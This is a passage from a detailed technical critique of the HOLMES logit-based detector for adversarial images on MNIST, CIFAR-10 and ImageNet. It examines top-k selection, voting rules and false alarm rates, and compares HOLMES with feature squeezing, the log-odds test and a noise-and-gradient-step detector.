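Wen keeps only the k largest logits of each example and trains a single detector on examples of all classes. Wen gives two reasons for expecting this to work. Researchers often judge ImageNet classifiers by whether the right label is among the five most likely, which suggests that the largest logits matter most. Also, in the example of the 3 and the 9, the two logits that moved most were both among the three largest.

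The second reason is weaker for a targeted attack on ImageNet. A randomly chosen target may start out ranked far down the list of 1,000 classes, but its logit is the largest by the end of a successful attack. If the attack stopped early, the true class's logit is probably close behind, so the top-k logits of the finished example would include both. The detector is not given their starting values.

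For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wen combined a top-9 and a top-8 detector with ten per-label detectors. The ten count as one detector because only one of them is used on each image. For ImageNet, Wen used only top-k detectors, with k = 20, 40 and 60. The top-9 and top-8 detectors hardly test top-k selection, since they drop only one or two of ten logits. On ImageNet, even the top-60 detector drops 948 of 1,008.

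### Three rules for combining the answers

HOLMES has three detectors for each dataset, and they may disagree about an image, so Wen proposes three voting rules. The "any" rule flags an image if at least one detector flags it, the "majority" rule if at least two do, and the "all" rule only if all three do.

The choice of rule trades missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose each detector catches 95% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean images, and that the detectors make their mistakes independently. The combined rates would be:

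| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.99% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| All | 85.7% | 0.01% |

In this example, the majority rule is better than a single detector on both measures. The improvement depends on the detectors making mistakes independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, every rule would give 95% and 5%, the same as a single detector.

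HOLMES's ImageNet detectors are unlikely to be independent. One receives the 20 largest logits, another the 40 largest and the third the 60 largest, so all three receive the same top 20. Wen also drew the training data for all three from the same set of examples. An unusual clean photograph that causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in the others.

*Hawkeye* (Koo, Roth and Bagchi, 2019) measures this problem in a similar system. Its detector rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of some step, runs the original and rounded images through the classifier, and uses the differences between the two sets of logits as its input. The paper combines a detector that uses steps of 64 with one that uses steps of 128, and flags an image only if both detectors do.

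On MNIST, the two detectors had false alarm rates of 3.8% and 5.1%. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm on 0.19% of images, and the measured rate was 0.2%. On ImageNet, the separate rates were about 18% and 19%, so independent errors would give a joint rate of 3.5%, but the measured rate was 8.8%. The two ImageNet detectors often raised false alarms on the same photographs, even though they compared each photograph with different copies of it. Three detectors that read nested parts of one list of logits probably share even more mistakes.

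### What top-k selection compresses

Wen presents top-k selection as the remedy for the shortage of adversarial examples that kept DCN from being used on ImageNet. HOLMES uses only the largest logits, "so we compress the training dataset and provide detectors with adequate knowledge". At k = 20, this shortens each example from 1,008 numbers to 20, but the number of examples stays at about 5,000. Top-k selection also doesn't speed up the attack that makes them, because the attack still runs on the classifier with all its outputs.

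Shorter examples help because a detector with fewer inputs has fewer weights to learn. If its first layer has 100 units, it needs 100,800 weights to read all 1,008 logits, but only 2,000 to read 20. The number of training examples per input gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Detector reads | Reduction in numbers per example | Training examples per input |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,008 logits | none | 5 |
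| the top 60 | 94% | 83 |
| the top 40 | 96% | 125 |
| the top 20 | 98% | 250 |

A network trained on five examples per input could easily learn accidental features of its training set, such as a slightly high logit for "modem" in a handful of adversarial examples. This is much less likely with 250 examples per input.

The shortage of clean photographs is probably worse than the shortage of examples overall. If the ImageNet set had the same composition as the MNIST set at half the size, it contained only about 500 clean photographs. If these were drawn at random, they would cover about 390 of the 1,000 classes. A detector that uses every logit would have no clean examples from the other 610. A top-k detector can still work on those classes if clean images of different classes have similar top-k logits.

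Top-k selection also preserves the variance clue, which gets weaker as classes are added. In the simplified case above, with one logit at 50 and nine at 0, an attack that leaves two logits tied at 20 and the rest at 0 lowers the variance from 225 to 64. With a thousand classes, the same attack lowers it from 2.5 to 0.8, and ordinary variation among the other 998 logits could easily hide such a small difference. If only the 20 largest logits are used, the variance falls from 119 to 36. A neural network does not have to calculate a variance, but removing the other logits also leaves it with less irrelevant variation to deal with.

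A detector for ImageNet can also be trained without discarding any logits. Koo and colleagues trained a network with four fully connected layers on all 1,000 logit differences. They used the classifier's own 1.28 million training images, or about 1,280 clean images for each of the detector's 1,000 inputs, and generated adversarial versions with fast attacks. Against FGSM, their detector had an AUC of 0.97 on ImageNet. However, its false alarm rate of about 18% is too high for many uses, and they tested it only on FGSM and its iterative version. Li and colleagues also trained a network on all 1,000 logits, using PGD on the whole training set. Researchers with a small training set can therefore keep only the top k logits or use a fast attack to produce a larger set.

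### What a detector gains and loses without class names

An attack that makes the classifier label a bee as a palace affects different positions in the full list of logits than one that makes it label a cardigan as a modem. The cardigan example therefore does little to train the detector's weights for the bee and palace positions, even though both attacks do essentially the same thing.

Sorting the logits from largest to smallest removes this difference. Suppose the five largest logits are as follows:

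| Image | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bee | 17.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Bee turned into a palace | 10.3 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Clean cardigan | 16.2 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Cardigan turned into a modem | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one detector can learn from all classes at once. The first input is always the largest logit and the second is always the second largest, whichever classes they belong to. The detector can therefore learn the same clues from every adversarial example, a low largest logit and a second largest close to it. In principle, a network that takes all 1,008 logits as input could learn to find the two largest itself, but it would have to do so from the same 5,000 examples.

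This advantage depends on the kept logits being sorted, and Wen does not say whether they are. If they stay in class order, the largest logit may be the third of the 20 inputs for one image and the seventeenth for another, so an input's position would not identify a class or a rank. The detector could still use features that do not depend on order, such as the sum of the 20 values, but it would have to find the largest logit again for each image. Wen built HOLMES with TensorFlow, whose top-k function returns sorted values by default, so the logits were probably sorted.

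Researchers have faced a similar choice in membership inference, the task of finding out whether a particular image was in a classifier's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) describes one method that trains a separate model for each class on the full list of probabilities, and another that uses only the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to. The second method needs just one model or threshold for all classes.

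Discarding the class names can also lose evidence. Li and colleagues found that almost all the attacks they studied left traces on a few fixed classes, which they call supporting classes, even though the wrong label could be any class in the dataset. A top-k detector cannot use these traces because its inputs don't show which class each logit belongs to. The logits of the supporting classes may also not be among the k largest, in which case the detector does not receive them.

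Li and colleagues' network also had a harder task than detection. It had to restore the original label, which is impossible without knowing which logit belongs to which class. With 10,000 hidden units, it gave the correct label for 75.4% of PGD examples against ResNet-50, whose own accuracy under the attack was close to zero. A single-layer version was correct for only 41.9%. The full list of logits evidently still contains much information about the true class after an attack, but extracting it took a large network and the whole ImageNet training set.

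How much information the largest logits retain depends on the classifier and on k. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of detecting images unlike those a classifier was trained on. A simple and strong method for this uses only the largest logit. Adding other logits from the top k, chosen separately for each classifier, reduced the false positive rate by 6.73% on an ImageNet benchmark. This supports using more than the largest logit, but the images were not adversarial. Wen chose 20, 40 and 60 without reporting a comparison with other values for ImageNet. Such a comparison needs experiments that change only the number of outputs.

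### How close the runner-up is

Top-k selection can make a detector easier to train, but it doesn't change the classifier's logits. A simple model shows one way these may become less useful as classes are added. Suppose the true class has a logit of 6 and the other logits are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The runner-up is the largest of these draws. It averages about 1.5 with ten classes (nine draws) and about 3.2 with 1,000 classes (999 draws), because more draws give more chances of an unusually high value.

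An untargeted attack only has to bring the second-largest logit level with the largest. If it lowers the largest and raises the second-largest at the same rate, they meet halfway. In the last column of the table, the largest logit is higher for the 1,000-class classifier, for reasons explained below.

| | 10 classes | 1,000 classes, same winning logit | 1,000 classes, same probability |
|---|---|---|---|
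| Winning logit, clean image | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Average runner-up | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gap | 4.5 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Largest logit after the attack | 3.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Drop in the largest logit | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

With the winning logit fixed at 6, going from ten classes to 1,000 shrinks the gap between the two largest logits on clean images from 4.5 to 2.8 and the drop caused by the attack from 2.3 to 1.4. This weakens both clues, and keeping only the top k logits does not help because they still include the two largest.

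The false alarm rate can also rise with the number of classes. Suppose the winning logit varies from one clean image to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a detector flags every image whose gap is below 1. The detector would wrongly flag about 1.5% of clean images if the classifier has ten classes and about 13% if it has 1,000.

The result depends heavily on keeping the winning logit at 6. In this model, a logit of 6 gives the winner a probability of about 96% among ten classes but only about 20% among 1,000, because the exponentials of 999 small logits have a large sum. To reach 96% with 1,000 classes, the classifier needs a winning logit of about 10.7. The gap would then be 7.5 (last column), wider than with ten classes. More classes therefore bring the runner-up closer to the winner unless the winning logit rises enough to compensate.

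The choice of target matters too. If an attacker tries nine random wrong labels, as Wen did on ImageNet, the highest of their logits starts at about 1.5 on average, the same as with ten classes. With the winning logit at 6, the attack would again end at about 3.7, so the extra 990 classes would make almost no difference. They help only an attacker who considers all 999 wrong labels or directly targets the runner-up, whose logit is closer to the winning one.

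Real logits are not independent either. A photograph of a Persian cat also raises the logits of other cats, so the second-largest logit may be close to the largest because the dataset contains similar classes, regardless of how many classes it has. Some clean photographs will have two nearly equal top logits, like an image from an attack that stops early. Wen trained the detectors only on clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, which leaves out many of these close cases, and Inception v3 mislabels about a fifth of ImageNet photographs.

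## The HOLMES experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wen tested HOLMES with one classifier per dataset, first against attackers who did not know about the detectors. On ImageNet, the three top-k detectors together caught more than 99% of the adversarial examples, but only under the most sensitive voting rule, which also flagged 26.6% of clean photographs.

### Classifiers, training data and attacks

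| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy on training images | 99.98% | 99.74% | not given |
| Classifier's accuracy on test images | 99.42% | 77.96% | 78.8% |
| Examples for training the detectors | about 10,000 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Attacks in the training set | CW (L2), FGSM | CW (L2), FGSM | CW (L2), FGSM |
| Attacks in the test | CW (L2, L0, L-infinity), FGSM, JSMA | CW (L2, L0, L-infinity), FGSM, JSMA | CW (L2) |
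| Detectors | per-label set, top 9, top 8 | per-label set, top 9, top 8 | top 20, top 40, top 60 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier was weak for its time. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used one with a test accuracy of 94.84%. The accuracy of Wen's classifier was almost 22 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so it had largely memorised the training set. Wen noticed this but kept the classifier, because Carlini and Wagner had not optimised theirs either.

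For the L2 test, Wen picked 500 correctly labelled clean images from each dataset and attacked each towards nine wrong labels, chosen at random on ImageNet, making 4,500 targeted examples per dataset. Wen used only 100 images for the slower L0 and L-infinity versions of CW, and for JSMA. FGSM often failed on MNIST, so Wen made another 2,000 examples and discarded the failures.

The detectors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were not trained on JSMA or the two slower versions of CW, so testing on these attacks measured how well they detect unfamiliar ones. ImageNet had no such test, because its only test attack was also used in training. The claim that HOLMES detects unseen attacks is therefore based only on the two ten-class datasets.

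Testing either of the slower versions of CW on 100 ImageNet examples would have taken about 17 hours at Wen's ten minutes per example. Xu and colleagues ran both attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the same model of graphics card and a smaller classifier. Depending on the target label, their L0 attack took 367 to 426 seconds per example on CIFAR-10 and about twice as long, 608 to 979 seconds, on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes and much larger images.

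### Detection rates and false alarms

The false alarm rates under the three voting rules were:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.17% | 15.95% | 26.6% |
| Majority | 1.64% | 9.19% | 7.4% |
| All | 0.78% | 4.96% | 2.4% |

On ImageNet, the detection rates for the L2 version of CW were:

| Rule | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.91% | 100% |
| Majority | 98.02% | 97.5% |
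| All | 94.82% | 91.5% |

Only the "any" rule reached 99% detection. The majority rule's detection rate was about two points lower, but its false alarm rate was 7.4% instead of 26.6%, so most operators would probably prefer it.

Detection was hardly worse on ImageNet than on the small datasets, but the datasets differed much more in their false alarms. In a separate test with the attack's confidence setting, κ, at 2 instead of 0, Wen's majority rule caught 100% of the L2 examples on MNIST and 99.33% on CIFAR-10.

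The untargeted results deserve less weight than the targeted ones. Wen derived the untargeted attack from the targeted one, which had tried only nine random labels per photograph. A genuine untargeted attack on ImageNet would usually end in a class similar to the true one. If each class has ten close relatives, nine random labels include at least one of them for only about 9% of photographs, so the attacker could rarely use the easiest labels. The sample may also have been small, since 97.5% and 91.5% are whole numbers of images out of 200, but not out of 500.

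### What voting contributed

Wen presents HOLMES as an improvement on systems with a single detector. The published rates make it possible to work out how a single detector did on average. Adding the rates for the three rules counts an image once for each detector that flags it, so the total equals the sum of the three detectors' separate rates. On ImageNet, the average false alarm rate of a single detector was therefore:

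(26.6% + 7.4% + 2.4%) / 3 ≈ 12.1%

The table gives the same average for each dataset. The last row is the rate the majority rule would have had if the three detectors had equal false alarm rates and made mistakes independently.

| False alarm rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single detector | 1.9% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Majority rule, measured | 1.64% | 9.19% | 7.4% |
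| Majority rule, independent mistakes | 0.1% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

Voting helped on ImageNet, where it also raised the detection rate for targeted attacks from an average of 97.6% to 98.02%. It made little difference to false alarms on the small datasets, probably because the top-9 and top-8 detectors there take nearly the same logits as input.

The ImageNet detectors also shared many mistakes. All three flagged the same 2.4% of clean photographs, about 13 times the 0.18% expected if their mistakes were independent. These averages can hide differences between the detectors. For example, one detector could have caused most of the false alarms under the "any" rule, and an operator would then do better to drop it than to keep it.

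The composition of the training set may explain some of the false alarms. Wen's MNIST training set contained at least nine adversarial examples for every clean one, so a network trained on it learns that most inputs are adversarial. At a ratio of nine to one, an ideal detector would output exactly 0.5 for a pattern of logits that is nine times as likely to come from a given clean image as from a given adversarial example. It would flag a slightly more suspicious pattern, even though that pattern is still much more typical of clean images.

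If Wen used the same mixture for the other datasets and did not reweight the examples, the 0.5 threshold was too low for ordinary use. An operator can raise the threshold without retraining, but Wen reports no results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms a higher one would remove. Li and colleagues, who trained a network to correct labels, used a less lopsided mixture than Wen's, with 30% clean examples.

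### Clean photographs from ten classes

Wen measured the ImageNet false alarm rates on 5,000 clean photographs from only ten of the 1,000 classes. The classifier still produced all 1,008 logits, so the photographs could resemble any class in the dataset. But the results don't directly measure false alarms on photographs from the other 990 classes.

With 5,000 photographs, a rate of 7.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. This margin ignores differences between classes, which could matter more. If the false alarm rate varies from class to class with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over ten random classes would typically be off by 1.6 points, and the true rate for all of ImageNet could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Narrowing this range would require testing more classes, not more photographs of the same ten. Using five photographs from each of the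 1,000 classes would narrow it considerably without enlarging the test.

Most of the photographs probably came from the classifier's own training set. ImageNet has only 50 validation images and 100 test images per class, so for ten classes those sets can supply at most 1,500 of the 5,000 photographs. A classifier is usually more confident on images it was trained on, and the memorising CIFAR-10 classifier is an extreme example. Higher confidence means a larger winning logit, so a detector that flags small winning logits raises fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate on new photographs could therefore be higher than 7.4%.

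### The comparison by AUC

Wen also compared HOLMES with two other detectors by AUC. One was DCN, by Wen and colleagues, and the other was feature squeezing. The ImageNet part of the comparison looks like this:

| Detector | AUC | Classifier | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES, targeted | 98.3% | Inception v3 | CW (L2) |
| HOLMES, untargeted | 98.2% | Inception v3 | CW (L2) |
| Feature squeezing | 94.24% | MobileNet | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and six versions of CW |
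| DCN | blank | none | none |

The AUC of HOLMES rests on only three measured points, one per voting rule. The two HOLMES figures in the table are what one gets by joining these points, and the corners of the graph, with straight lines. For the targeted attack, the calculation is:

| False alarm rate | Average detection rate | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.4% | 47.4% | 0.011 |
| 2.4% to 7.4% | 96.4% | 0.048 |
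| 7.4% to 26.6% | 99.0% | 0.190 |
| 26.6% to 100% | 99.96% | 0.734 |
| Total | | 0.983 |

Using straight lines does not exaggerate the result, because an operator could reach any point on a line between two rules by choosing between them at random for each image. A curve with more thresholds would probably lie above the lines. However, about three quarters of the area comes from false alarm rates above 26.6%, where no one would run a detector, and there are no measurements below 2.4%, where a busy service would need to operate. The straight line implies a detection rate of about 40% at a false alarm rate of 1%, but the true rate could be far higher.

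The figure for feature squeezing comes from a different experiment. It equals the AUC that Xu and colleagues measured on ImageNet, using nine attacks and a classifier that labelled 68.36% of images correctly. The attacks included FGSM and BIM, which feature squeezing detected poorly. Wen's feature squeezing figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so Wen may have rerun the method on these smaller datasets and copied only the ImageNet result.

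The gap is narrower on the attack that both experiments used. With a false alarm rate of 8.33%, the feature squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues caught 91.5% of L2 CW examples aimed at the next class in the list and 100% of those aimed at the least likely class. Wen's majority rule caught 98.02% of examples aimed at random classes, with a false alarm rate of 7.4%. HOLMES may well be somewhat better on this attack, but the classifiers and targets differ, and Xu and colleagues tested only about 50 successful examples of each kind. The four-point difference in AUC does not reliably measure HOLMES's advantage.

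DCN would have been the most useful comparison for judging top-k selection, because it reads all the logits, but its ImageNet entry is blank.

### How many alarms would be correct

Wen's tests used similar numbers of clean and adversarial images. With 4,500 targeted examples and 5,000 clean photographs, the majority rule raised about 4,780 alarms, of which 92% were correct. In practice, adversarial examples are likely to be much rarer. Suppose that a service receives a million images and that one in 10,000 is adversarial:

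| Rule | Adversarial examples caught, of 100 | Clean images flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.9 | 265,973 | 0.04% |
| Majority | 98.0 | 73,993 | 0.13% |
| All | 94.8 | 23,998 | 0.39% |

Under the majority rule, a person checking the alarms would look at about 750 clean photographs for each adversarial one. The "all" rule reduces this to about 250 but misses five adversarial examples instead of two, which seems worthwhile in this setting. Half of the alarms under the majority rule would be correct only if 7% of all incoming images were adversarial.

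The same problem arises on MNIST, which has only ten classes. The lowest false alarm rate there was 0.78%. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, only about 1.3% of the alarms would be correct at that rate, even if the detectors caught every adversarial digit. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, and none of the nine rates that Wen reports is close to that.

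The service might accept rechecking 7.4% of its images with a slower classifier, but not blocking 7.4% of its users' photographs. The detection rate is for attackers who do not know about HOLMES. A later section covers attackers who do.

### The number of classes and the accuracy of the classifier

The results suggest that the number of classes is not the main cause of false alarms. The average single detector flagged 1.9% of clean images on MNIST, 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 12.1% on ImageNet, so most of the increase occurred between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes. Under the majority and "all" rules, the rate was higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Only the "any" rule gave ImageNet a clearly higher rate.

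The classifiers' accuracy fits the pattern better. The MNIST classifier mislabelled 0.58% of test images, the CIFAR-10 classifier 22.04% and the ImageNet classifier 21.2%. The false alarm rates under the majority rule rank in the same order as these error rates.

Low logits may explain the connection. Aigrain and Detyniecki covered parts of handwritten digits with black patches until the classifier mislabelled them, and found that these ordinary errors also had lower logits than correctly labelled digits. A detector that relies on low logits may flag such images even though nobody has attacked them. Wen's detectors were especially likely to do so, because the classifier had labelled all their clean training images correctly.

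A rough calculation suggests the effect could be large. If the detectors flagged 35% of the clean images that the classifier mislabels and no others, the false alarm rates would be 0.2% on MNIST, 7.7% on CIFAR-10 and 7.4% on ImageNet. The measured rates under the majority rule were 1.64%, 9.19% and 7.4%. The 35% was chosen to match ImageNet, so only the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rates test the calculation. The calculation assumes that the clean test images included mislabelled ones at the usual rate. That rate would be too high for ImageNet if most of its clean test images came from the training set.

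Some of these alarms may be useful to an operator who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels, because they flag mislabelled photographs even when no one has tampered with them. They still count as false alarms if the purpose is to find attackers.

Aigrain and Detyniecki provide independent evidence that a logit detector can get much worse without any increase in the number of classes. They trained their network once for MNIST and once for CIFAR-10, and set its threshold to accept 95% of the correctly labelled clean images. At that threshold it missed the following shares of adversarial examples:

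| Attack | Missed on MNIST | Missed on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 13.8% | 7.3% |
| FGSM | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepFool | 2.9% | 71.6% |

The network missed almost no DeepFool examples on MNIST but most of them on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have ten classes. It did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST against BIM, so CIFAR-10 is not harder for every attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki note that a simpler test, a threshold on the classifier's largest probability, worked better on the CIFAR-10 DeepFool examples. It separated them from clean images quite well because the classifier gave its wrong label an average probability of only 54%.

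These results are evidence against the idea that the number of classes alone determines how many false alarms a logit detector raises, but they don't rule out that it has some effect. Wen used different detectors on ImageNet, and top-k selection or a better classifier could have offset any effect of the extra 990 classes.

### The comparison that is missing

Wen writes that top-k selection increases accuracy and reduces training time. That may be true, but the ImageNet experiment has no detector that takes all 1,008 logits as input to compare with the top-k detectors. Such a detector might have flagged far more clean photographs, or it might have done just as well.

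The comparison would need little extra work. The slow part of the experiment is making adversarial examples, and Wen had already made them. The logits of 5,000 examples take up about 20 megabytes, and training another small network on them should take minutes. A useful version would have these features:

- **The same training examples for every detector.** The detectors would differ only in their inputs, for example the top 5, 20, 60 and 200 logits and the full 1,008.
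- **Two versions of the full list.** One would keep the logits in class order and the other would sort them by size. If sorting alone closed the gap to the top-k detectors, the benefit would come from removing the class names and not from discarding the small logits.
- **Several sizes of training set.** Top-k selection is supposed to help when examples are scarce, so its advantage should shrink as the training set grows from 5,000 examples to 50,000 or more.
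- **Clean test images from all 1,000 classes.** They should come from the validation set, which the classifier has not seen, and include the images it mislabels.
- **Full curves for each detector.** Comparing detection rates at the same false alarm rate, such as 1%, would avoid mixing up a better detector with a different threshold.

Training each detector several times from different random starting weights would also show how much the results vary by chance. With only 5,000 examples, two runs of the same detector might differ as much as a top-20 detector differs from a top-60 detector.

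Generating the larger training sets would be the only slow part. Xu and colleagues needed 21 to 29 seconds for each L2 CW example on ImageNet, so 50,000 examples would take 12 to 17 days on one of their graphics cards, and longer with Inception v3. A fast attack such as PGD would take much less time.

The comparison should also include more than one network design. When Li and colleagues added more hidden layers to their label-correcting network, it did worse on adversarial examples. A design that suits 20 inputs may not suit 1,008, so using Wen's small network for both could put the full list at a disadvantage.

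Other researchers would have to rebuild HOLMES before running this comparison, because Wen's preprint of May 2024 omits the link to the code "for anonymity". The omission suggests a submission to a journal or conference with anonymous review. HOLMES is also part of Wen's 2022 doctoral thesis, and its predecessor, DCN, appeared at a conference workshop in 2018. There is no known peer-reviewed version of HOLMES itself or independent replication of its ImageNet results.

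## Detectors tested on ImageNet by their own developers

Between 2017 and 2019, the developers of at least five detectors other than HOLMES tested them on ImageNet. None of the five needs an adversarial example for every pair of classes. Four of them caught most of the adversarial examples made by attackers unaware of the detector, with false alarm rates between 0.3% and 14.6%. The fifth, a threshold on the largest logit, raises hardly any false alarms, but its developers did not measure how many attacks it catches.

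### Comparing an image with simplified copies

Feature squeezing assumes that a classifier gives similar probabilities to a clean image and to a simplified copy of it. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues made three copies of each photograph:

- one with 32 levels per colour channel instead of 256
- one in which the median of a 2 × 2 window replaces each pixel
- one that averages each small patch with similar patches nearby.

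For each copy, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the copy's 1,000 probabilities and those of the original. The total is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if all the probability moves to other classes. The detector flags the photograph if the largest of the three totals is above 1.21, which corresponds to about 61% of the probability moving.

The detection rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were similar. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at the next class in the list and the second for attacks aimed at the least likely class.

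| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW, L2 | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| CW, L-infinity | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| CW, L0 | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| All attacks | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The CIFAR-10 total also includes JSMA, which ran out of memory on ImageNet.

FGSM examples are hard to detect this way because FGSM changes the image more. On ImageNet its average L2 change was 3.0, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the L2 version of CW. The median filter alone restored the right label for 22% of the FGSM examples but for more than 80% of the L2 CW examples. The L0 version of CW makes even larger changes, but it concentrates them in a few isolated pixels, which a median filter removes easily.

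The thresholds also show how stable the classifier is on clean images, because Xu and colleagues chose each one so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it. With the 2 × 2 median filter alone, the threshold was 0.003 on MNIST, 1.13 on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 on ImageNet. Almost all of the increase came between the two ten-class datasets. The filter barely affects a handwritten digit, but it removes much of the detail in a colour picture 32 pixels wide. The threshold hardly rose between ten classes and 1,000, although ImageNet photographs are larger and lose relatively less detail, which may have hidden some effect of the extra classes.

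In a conference poster, Xu and colleagues give the false alarm rate as about 5%, which was their target. On ImageNet photographs they had not used to set the threshold, the rate was 8.3%.

### The log-odds test and its million class pairs

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) add random noise to an image and measure how the logits change. They define the log-odds of each class other than the predicted one as its logit minus the predicted class's logit. Noise changes these log-odds little for a clean image, but for an adversarial example it partly undoes the attack and so raises the true class's log-odds.

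The test has three steps:

1. For every pair of classes, record the mean and standard deviation of the change that noise causes in clean training images.
2. For a new image, measure the average change for each possible z, subtract the pair's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Flag the image if the result for any z exceeds the threshold for that pair.

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a photograph of a bee as a palace. If adding noise to clean palace photographs raises the bee logit relative to the palace logit by an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a rise of 3 in the attacked photograph is five standard deviations above average. The test flags the photograph and can also suggest "bee" as the correct label.

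For ImageNet, the mean, standard deviation and threshold of each of the 999,000 pairs come to about 3 million numbers, or 12 megabytes for each type of noise. They only need to be computed once, but passing the noisy images through the classifier is slow. Roth and colleagues used 256 noisy copies per image for each type and strength of noise, so the 1.2 million training images need about 307 million passes for each combination. With ResNet-50 and the graphics card assumed earlier for PGD, this would take about 14 hours, and it would take just as long for the same number of images in ten classes.

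The number of classes matters more for false alarms, because the test makes 999 comparisons on each ImageNet photograph and only nine on each CIFAR-10 image. If each comparison independently flagged 1% of clean images by mistake, the test would flag 8.6% of clean images with ten classes and nearly all of them with 1,000. To keep the total at 1%, each comparison could flag only about 0.1% of clean images with ten classes and 0.001% with 1,000. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises only modestly, from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations, and an adversarial example that reaches five would still exceed it.

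An operator could not measure such rare events separately for each pair, because a rate of 0.001% means one clean image in 100,000 and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. The operator would have to assume a distribution or share thresholds between pairs, and dividing by the standard deviation makes sharing reasonable. Roth and colleagues do not explain how they set the thresholds for so many pairs. All 999 comparisons include the same change in the predicted class's logit, so they are far from independent, and the real penalty for having more classes is probably smaller than in this calculation.

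Their results were better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 73.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 93.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 96.2% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 76.5% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
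| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 70.1% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 73.3% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate fell as the classifier's accuracy rose, which fits the pattern in the HOLMES results. On ImageNet there was no such pattern, and one of the two most accurate classifiers had the highest false alarm rate. This test measures how the logits change, not how large they are, so it may be less likely to flag a clean photograph just because the classifier is unsure of it.

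A false alarm rate of 0.3% is low for ImageNet, but a service that receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, would still get about 3,000 false alarms. About 3% of all alarms would be correct, compared with 0.4% under the strictest HOLMES rule.

All the ImageNet results are for the L-infinity version of PGD, with each colour value changing by at most 2 steps out of 255. To save computation, Roth and colleagues tried other attacks only on CIFAR-10, where the test detected 91.6% of attacks made with the L2 version of CW, with 4.8% false alarms. Later researchers used PGD with a custom objective to expose flaws in the test, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes.

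### Noise and gradient steps

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combine a noise test with a test of how easily an image can be attacked. Noise rarely changes the classifier's answer for a clean image, but a deliberate attack changes it in a few steps. They expected an adversarial example to lack at least one of these properties. If it lies just across a class boundary, noise easily pushes it back. If the attacker moves it further in to resist noise, a second attack needs more steps to change its class.

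The detector measures three numbers for each image:

- the total change in the probabilities after adding noise
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach any other class.

It flags the image if any of the three exceeds its threshold. Three thresholds are enough for any number of classes.

Yu and colleagues tested their detector on ResNet-101 with one ImageNet validation photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of CW examples when attackers did not know about the detector and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is about four times the one Roth and colleagues used. When Yu and colleagues raised it to 0.1, which often makes the changes visible, the detection rate fell to 89.6% for PGD and 57.0% for CW.

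The developers compared the detector's performance on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about the detector and tried to satisfy all its criteria at once. The table gives the lowest detection rate among six attack settings on each dataset.

| False alarm rate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.7% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 37.4% | 49.0% |

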